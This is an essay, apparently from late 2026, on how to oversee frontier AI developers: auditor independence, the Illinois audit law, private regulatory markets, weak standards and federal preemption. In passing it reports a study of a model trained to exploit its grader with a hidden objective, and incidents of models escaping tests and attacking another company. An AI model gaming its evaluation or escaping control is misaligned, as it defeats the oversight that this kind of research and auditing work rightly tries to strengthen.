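An agency that regulates only one industry would deal mostly with that industry's lawyers and engineers, and its staff would have few places outside that industry to use their skills. The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart envision would be less exposed to this problem because it would also handle competition and data protection across the technology sector, though it would still deal with many of the same large companies.

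The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Teachout accepts that expert agencies can help if other enforcers back them up, and a new federal agency need not reduce the states' powers. The choice becomes much harder if Congress offers a federal agency in exchange for those powers. According to Roll Call, a draft framework by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would do something like this, combining a permanent legal basis for the federal centre and new provisions on frontier safety with the preemption of many state AI laws. If the centre had $20 million a year and no power to compel access, the country would be replacing several independent enforcers with one that depended on companies' cooperation.

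## Can private auditors be trusted to check AI companies?

A public regulator can leave some of its checking to private auditors. Illinois will make each large developer hire an outside auditor, which costs the state little and draws on experts who might never take a government job. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it, so the auditor has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Evidence from audits of factories and company accounts suggests that this conflict of interest can do great damage and better rules can reduce it.

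### What an audit can examine

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs, and each needs different access.

| What the auditor asks | What it needs to see | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its safety framework? | The full framework, records of release decisions, test logs and staff | Whether the framework is any good |
| Is the framework adequate? | The developer's analysis of how its models could cause harm, and results from unreleased models | Whether the developer follows it |
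| Are the test results right? | The model itself, complete test transcripts and enough computing to repeat the tests | Dangers that nobody tested for |

Suppose a framework says the developer will add filters before releasing any model that scores above 60% on a virology test. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the date of the score with the date the filters went live. Judging whether the framework is adequate requires a biologist who can say whether a model scoring 55% could already help someone make a weapon. Checking whether the score is right requires repeating the test, preferably on a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, because a model may refuse to answer questions it is able to answer.

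An auditor's access to a model can determine whether the auditor finds anything wrong. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with what Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that questions and answers alone are not enough.

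Developers have a fair reason to limit access, since anyone who can copy a model's weights could leak them. But they can also use limits to control what an inquiry examines. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's terms kept them from assessing how well its safeguards had worked.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required many polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

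Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Auditors under the old system had filed largely false reports. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors had invented them.

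Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful at the factories where the central fund paid them, so the reform didn't work just by selecting more honest people. The factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. This was small compared with the differences between factories, but it happened without the state tightening its limits.

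The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Honest readings mattered partly because the regulator could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off. If it had lacked these powers, the factories might have ignored the new audits.

AI audits would be harder to reform in this way. If two technicians get very different readings from the same chimney, at least one has probably made a mistake, but two experts can honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. Repeat checks would work best for test results, since a second auditor can run the same test on the same model. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of auditors, and few organisations can currently examine a frontier model.

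### What changed after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the following year, after admitting that its accounts, which Andersen had approved, overstated profits and left out debts. The American accounting reform that followed still let companies pay their auditors.

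Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At companies listed on American stock markets, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers being audited, now hires the auditor. The auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years. The act also created a public board, funded by a levy on listed companies, that inspects auditors' work and can fine or ban them.

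Auditors still make many mistakes. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it examined. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so the rate across all audits may be lower. Inspections also work badly if auditors know in advance which audits the board will inspect. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that included altering past audits after its staff obtained the board's confidential inspection plans.

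It is hard to tell how much the Act improved company accounts, because it applied to nearly all companies listed in the United States at about the same time, leaving no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit duty as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The auditors' independence will depend on the details, and the law's safeguards are closer to those of American accounting before Enron than to those of the Gujarat experiment.

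| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, but rarely |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central fund | Technicians who repeat some measurements |
| American company accounts since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | A public board |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No designated body |

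The Illinois Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. But the Act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from also selling consulting to the developer, as Andersen did to Enron, and it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The same auditor can serve indefinitely, and the Act sets no penalty for careless auditing.

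Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting. AI safety has no standards as settled as accounting's, so the first auditors will have to decide what a thorough audit involves, and a developer can choose an auditor whose definition it likes.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including full versions of whatever the developer publishes with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict its notes and copies. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they would make the auditor's reasoning harder to check later. The Act doesn't mention access to the models themselves. Since the auditor's task is to check compliance, a developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need to test them.

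The Illinois Act limits the audit to one section, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for handling incidents without checking whether it reported all of them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

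The audit report must describe any material departure from that section, the developer's reasons for it and possible improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, which at least puts their own reputation at stake.

The developer must publish a summary of the report along with the redacted copy. The Act entitles the attorney general only to a redacted copy, so the office might have to use its other investigative powers to obtain the rest. The restriction is strange, because the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the state could have read the full report without making it public.

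A bad report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer broke its own framework, and might use the report as evidence, but the developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or respond to them. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about audits of very large online platforms. A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has one month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so.

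Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory. A trial could prompt a developer to fix faults a year early. But it could also show the developer which auditors are lenient, and the law would not require the developer to publish the result.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has also sought audits, but only through promises from AI companies. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for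 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to know what the minimum standards are. An auditor can still do useful work in that time, such as learning how a company makes decisions. But a company that has already hired an auditor and set up a safety team will have a reason to argue for standards that fit both.

Illinois bars auditors with a financial stake in the developer and requires developers to publish at least part of the result. The Accord's audit deadline requires only that the auditor come from outside the company, and a company can meet both of the Accord's deadlines without publishing anything. In Illinois, a bad audit can lead to a lawsuit. A company that failed an audit under the Accord, or never hired an auditor, would have broken a promise but not necessarily a law, although lying to customers about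 an audit might violate consumer protection rules.

The Accord's main advantage is speed. Its auditors should start a year before those in Illinois, and six large clients could help create the audit profession that Illinois needs by 2028. Voluntary commitments would probably not qualify as a federal substitute for the Illinois Act, though a later federal rule based on them might.

Some of the Accord's critics sell audits and would profit from a compulsory, more demanding system. Readers should know that when these critics call for one, but it doesn't make them wrong. People who audit for a living may be the first to notice a missing safeguard, and their claims about which safeguards are missing are fairly easy to check against the Accord's terms.

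### A market for private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private bodies much more responsibility than an auditor has. They propose that governments set the results they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators, which could write rules, monitor the company and fine it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

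They believe that governments lack the skill to write technical rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies, which have more skill, don't answer to voters. A market would attract investors and engineers to supervision, and the government would still choose the goals. For example, an expert group in government could license companies that test whether models help terrorists make biological weapons. To get a licence, a testing company would have to show that its methods gave "high confidence" that a model it approved was not vulnerable to such misuse. The expert group would make this requirement more specific as it learned more.

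If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had a reason to be lenient, because the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark cite those agencies as a warning, along with Boeing's 737 MAX. In their design, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government suspends or revokes the licence of any that misses its targets.

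Judging private regulators by their results should work reasonably well where failures are common enough to count. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, the government will soon notice. Differences in the risk of catastrophe are harder to notice. Suppose the developers under a careful regulator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and those under a lax one have a 3% chance. After five years, the careful regulator would have a clean record 95% of the time and the lax one 86% of the time. The government would usually see two clean records, and the lax regulator would probably be cheaper because it ran fewer tests.

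The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods instead of waiting for disasters. It could give each regulator a model with a planted flaw, as Anthropic's researchers did with their four teams, and see which regulators found it. But this takes much of the expertise that the proposal assumes governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical staff and money for oversight, though they hope supervising five or ten regulators would be easier than supervising a thousand companies.

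Frontier AI has far fewer than a thousand companies, however. If three private regulators split the six companies named under the Accord equally, each would have two clients and might lose half its income by offending one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three regulated companies could hardly support competing regulators. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easy to switch regulators, but easier switching also makes a client's threat to leave more credible. A global market would help somewhat, because a regulator licensed in many countries would have more clients.

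### Protection from lawsuits as the reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. A developer could ask a licensed private body to certify that it met high safety and security standards, and the body would audit it every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for negligence or on similar grounds. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped during a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did, the victim could still sue.

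Ball expects developers to look for lenient certifiers and proposes a remedy. If a certifier was negligent, for instance by ignoring a client's breaches, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would have reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, because it could lose that protection after another client's disaster.

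The threat would deter companies only if they believed the government would carry it out. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and wants the government to reserve it for serious misconduct. But if a certifier served half the industry, officials might hesitate to punish several innocent developers for one developer's misconduct. A developer also can't easily see how closely its certifier inspects a rival. And a developer that could quickly switch certifiers might lose its protection for only a few weeks.

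The scheme's reward would also make lenient certifiers more valuable to careless developers than lenient auditors are now. Careless developers currently have to worry about lawsuits even if their auditors are lenient, but a certificate would remove many of those lawsuits. Ball suggests ways to weaken this protection, such as capping it at $500 million of property damage or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless a victim proves otherwise. These changes would protect victims better, but fewer developers might join.

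Certifiers would face the same hiring problem as a public regulator. Besides making staff sell their shares, Ball suggests keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

### Paying regulators to stay alert

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe work. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe companies move faster but risk a disaster. Over time, companies and regulators copy their most successful peers.

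Under what the paper calls bounty incentives, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under vigilant incentives, the government always pays the regulator, but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit, assuming that companies behave safely only when their regulator is careful. Careful regulation costs 1, the government's payment is 1.2, and careless regulators detect nothing.

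| Regulator | Profit with a bounty | Profit with vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | −1 | 0.2 |
| Careless | 0 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a careful regulator deters companies from cutting corners and then has nobody to catch. It has spent 1 on oversight and earned nothing, so it stops investing, and the companies cut corners again. With vigilant incentives, a careful regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, but a careless one has to return the payment because the companies it supervises are unsafe.

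Vigilant incentives didn't work perfectly even in the model. Some regulators became complacent after companies had been safe for a while, and unsafe work returned. A government regulator with the same ability to detect unsafe work deterred it more reliably, but also slowed companies down in cases where speed was worth the risk under the model's assumptions. Bova and colleagues therefore preferred the market when nobody knows how large the risks are. That preference depends heavily on how much harm falls on the public. When they assumed this harm was large, over-regulation was no longer an important concern.

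The model is a weaker answer to the worry about leniency than it first appears, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. Bova and colleagues expect companies would pay more to a regulator they thought would judge them favourably. If that premium were 0.5, a careless regulator would earn 0.5 and a careful one still only 0.2. The government would have to raise its payment above 1.5 to make careful regulation more profitable.

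To take the money back, the government must also be able to discover what a private regulator missed. It wouldn't have to repeat every inspection, since the technicians in Gujarat checked only a sample and auditors still became much more honest. Gujarat's reform also assigned auditors at random, so companies couldn't shop around. Assigning private AI regulators at random would remove most of the pressure to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark expect to produce better methods.

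## Is a flawed rule better than none?

Even an honest auditor can only check a company against the rules legislators have written, and every frontier AI law so far has faults. Legislators therefore often have to choose between passing a rule they know is flawed and waiting for a better one. Waiting may be right if the flawed rule would make people careless, be hard to undo, or make a stronger rule harder to pass.

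### How a flawed rule can do harm

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill covered only the largest models, so people might have believed that the law had dealt with dangerous AI even though a smaller model could still cause harm.

A rule does harm in this way only if someone relaxes because of it, and there is little sign that the public has. SB 53 has a similarly narrow scope, but most people have probably never heard of it, and nine months after it took effect, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described a public growing more sceptical of AI.

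Politicians may be easier to reassure. After AI executives met President Trump on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. He may have opposed legislation anyway, but a weak law could similarly give reluctant politicians an excuse not to pass a stronger one.

Cigarettes are a clearer example. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided to require packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress overrode it the next year, requiring only packets to carry a milder warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". For several years the law also stopped the FTC and the states from requiring any warning in advertisements. Tobacco companies later argued in court that smokers had known the risk because the packets carried a warning. In 1992 the Supreme Court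 ruled that a later version of the law blocked some legal claims that the companies should have given better warnings.

A flawed rule can also keep costing money long after people recognise the flaw. In 2009 EU legislators required websites to get visitors' consent before storing most cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise and track people. Websites responded with pop-up banners, which many people click away without reading. The European Commission proposed a remedy in November 2025, by which time an industry was selling banner software. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that early governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies", though it treats this as a reason to consider safety early rather than to wait.

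### What a flawed rule makes possible

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, that killed more than 100 people. The 1906 food and drug law was weak and did not require anyone to test a medicine for safety before selling it. But it did forbid misleading labels, and an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, which this one did not. The Food and Drug Administration used that technicality to seize the medicine, and its inspectors tracked down most of the supply.

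Without the 1906 law, the government would have had no legal basis to act and no inspectors to send. The EU's AI Act gave the AI Office a similar basis to act in 2026, when the office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests.

Congress passed a much stronger drug law in 1938, partly because of the deaths, so a disaster can lead to a good law. But Congress had a text ready because reformers had been working on the bill for five years. Germany acted faster after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, permanently closing eight of its 17 reactors within months. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the phase-out cost billions a year, mostly because coal replaced much of the nuclear power and the resulting air pollution killed people.

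Two cases are too few to show whether laws written after disasters are usually worse, and Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades before Fukushima. Still, legislators in a hurry will probably do better if they have an existing law to amend. Senator Brian Schatz told reporters in September 2026 that if AI caused a catastrophe before the November election, the Senate should return to Washington to "deal with it", but it would have had no federal frontier AI law to start from.

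### When a weak standard makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical game to show that a weak standard can make a product less safe than no standard would. The players are a regulator, a creator that builds a general-purpose AI model, and an adapter that turns it into a product such as a medical chatbot. They move in this order:

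1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the adapter, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The creator decides how safe to make its model, and pays for that.
4. The adapter decides how much more safety to add, at its own expense.
5. The product goes on sale and the companies divide the revenue.

Either company can walk away if it would lose money, in which case both earn nothing.

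In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, then

creator's profit = ½ × s₁ − s₀²

adapter's profit = ½ × s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

where s₀ is the level of safety the creator reaches and s₁ is the level of the finished product.

Without a rule, the adapter adds 0.25 to the product's safety level whatever the creator has done, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The creator adds 0.25 for the same reason. The safety level is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

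Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the adapter alone, which is below the product's current level. The creator can then add nothing and leave the adapter to supply the full 0.49, which the adapter will do because it still makes a tiny profit. The creator saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. Without the rule, the same cut would have halved the product's safety and cost the creator 0.125 in revenue, so the creator would not have made it.

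| Rule | Safety from the creator | Safety of the product | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the adapter | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety can be larger than 0.01. With these numbers, any standard for the adapter between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety unless it is so high that the companies give up.

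Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies split the revenue, some weak standard will backfire, provided each company gets a share. They also solve 49,686 versions of a richer game, in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Standards backfire in this game too when they are just below the level of safety the companies would choose without regulation and apply mainly to the adapter.

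The last row of the table shows that standards for both companies can leave everyone better off. Safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies would like this result even without a law, but they can't trust each other to produce it. Once the creator has raised safety to 0.5, the adapter can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it promised. The creator would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. A rule that binds both companies prevents this, so they have an honest reason to ask for regulation.

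The result depends most on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they did not, unregulated companies would spend nothing on it, and a weak rule could not reduce it further. Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would not be the developer's customers, so the game fits the reliability of a medical chatbot much better than it fits catastrophic risk.

The adapter must also be able to replace whatever safety the creator leaves out. A company that makes hospital software can't guard the creator's servers against thieves, though it can filter out bad advice. The game has only one creator, so the adapter can't punish a careless one by switching to a rival. The game also assumes that both companies always obey the standard, so it leaves out small fines and poor enforcement. The shape of the cost curve seems to matter less, since Laufer and colleagues expect nearly the same proof to work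 for steeper curves.

The frontier laws in the EU and the three states put their main duties on creators, so this result is not evidence against them. It would apply better to a law that excused creators and relied on weak duties for the businesses that use their models.

### Who has to produce the evidence?

Newsom said he wanted AI law to rest on evidence, but people who agree with that can still disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* includes predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to break a model's safeguards, as well as harm that has already happened. Randomised trials can often be required in medicine, but the report describes the science of testing AI as too immature for that. It also recommends policies that generate evidence for later ones. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, and colleagues made a similar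 case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), recommending more disclosure by developers and better protection for outside researchers who test models.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that calls for "evidence-based" policy can set too high a standard of proof and lead governments to neglect certain risks, because companies choose much of what outsiders see and past harms are easier to study than new ones. The paper also notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes that governments begin with rules that uncover evidence, such as duties to register models and report incidents.

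The historical examples are persuasive but one-sided, because an industry that asks for more evidence is sometimes right. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label while research continued. Scientists later found that saccharin caused tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

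The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want companies to disclose more and governments to learn from incidents. The hard cases are costly duties, such as a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The argument for acting before the evidence is complete works better for a cheap reporting duty than for an expensive one, because a danger that nobody has yet been able to study could justify almost any rule. But developers hold much of the missing evidence, so calls for more evidence are more credible from people who also support requiring developers to hand it over.

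### What a year's delay costs

Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and has a one-in-2,000 chance of happening in any year, so the expected harm is $500 million a year. A sound rule would prevent the disaster and cost companies $100 million a year. Legislators have a draft rule, but there is a 40% chance that it rests on a technical mistake, in which case it would cost the same and prevent nothing. In a year, everyone will know whether it does.

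If legislators act now, the expected cost in the first year is

0.6 × $100 million + 0.4 × ($100 million + $500 million) = $300 million

If legislators wait, the cost is $500 million. After that, the costs are the same either way, as long as they promptly fix any mistake and waiting produces a sound rule.

The table changes one assumption at a time. It adds up expected costs until there would be a sound rule whichever choice legislators made.

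| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $500 million | Acting |
| A mistake would last two years | $600 million | $600 million | Neither |
| A mistake would last three years | $900 million | $700 million | Waiting |
| The draft is 90% likely to be mistaken | $550 million | $500 million | Waiting |
| A mistaken rule would also do $600 million of permanent damage | $540 million | $500 million | Waiting |
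| The yearly chance of disaster is one in 8,000 | $150 million | $125 million | Waiting |
| Waiting for a sound rule takes two years | $400 million | $1 billion | Acting |

The chance of disaster is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The answer reverses if it falls below about one in 6,000, a third of the original figure, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of three. So two people can accept everything else in the example and still reach opposite conclusions.

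The duration of a mistake should be easier to estimate, and corrections so far have been slow. Colorado took two years to replace its AI Act, and the EU has yet to change its compute threshold. But a lasting mistake is expensive in this example mainly because it blocks the sound rule. If legislators could add a sound rule alongside the mistaken one, acting would cost only $580 million even if the mistake lasted three years, which is again less than the cost of waiting.

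### Federal preemption

A federal law that preempts state law can block better state rules nationwide. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, could have done so. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification with a block on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the block would have lasted three years and covered the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

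Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it preempted state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written. If Congress passed such preemption in early 2027, it would last until 2030 and could cancel the first Illinois audits before anyone learned whether they worked. CSIS argues that state laws are useful test beds and that Congress should learn from them instead of treating them as an obstacle.

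The three frontier laws are so similar that replacing them with one would save developers little. Supporters of preemption have a reasonable point about the cost of state AI laws more broadly, since states have introduced hundreds of AI bills and a company may have to follow many different laws.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI. If the federal duties on developers were weak, this division could resemble the arrangement that backfires in the game.

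In some respects, though, the bill is stronger than the state laws, so preemption could improve on them. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. An official in the Commerce Department would also license and oversee the outside verifiers, whereas in Illinois nobody is responsible for checking the auditors.

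In November Trahan's office went further and called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. That would greatly reduce the danger of a weak federal law, but someone would have to decide which state laws qualify. A state law might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but define incidents more narrowly, and it is not obvious whether that would protect people more or less than the federal law.

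The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already displace some of them. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power. But even a doubtful legal theory can put pressure on a state. Colorado rewrote its AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it.

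### The bills that stalled in the Senate

In mid-September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

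That day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

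Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*, reports that Warner intends to keep trying. The Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act had failed under the same procedure earlier that month, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) explains, so neither defeat shows how a majority would have voted.

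Cruz said that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". His objection to the board's authority is serious, because a board that can set standards for the whole industry is also a single target for capture. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned Congress not to legislate "hastily". According to Roll Call, he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with senators from both parties. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, supports compulsory testing before release, so opinion on the issue doesn't strictly follow party lines.

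At the start of December 2026, Congress had still passed neither a preemption law nor a mandatory review of new models. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House of Representatives, but any bill must also survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*. He welcomes this constraint because he expects it to favour light regulation.

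The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with floor preemption, under which states can keep stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may therefore have to choose between floor preemption and the president's signature. If they give up floor preemption, states could not make up for weak federal duties on developers in the areas the Act covers until Congress changed the law or its preemption of state laws expired.
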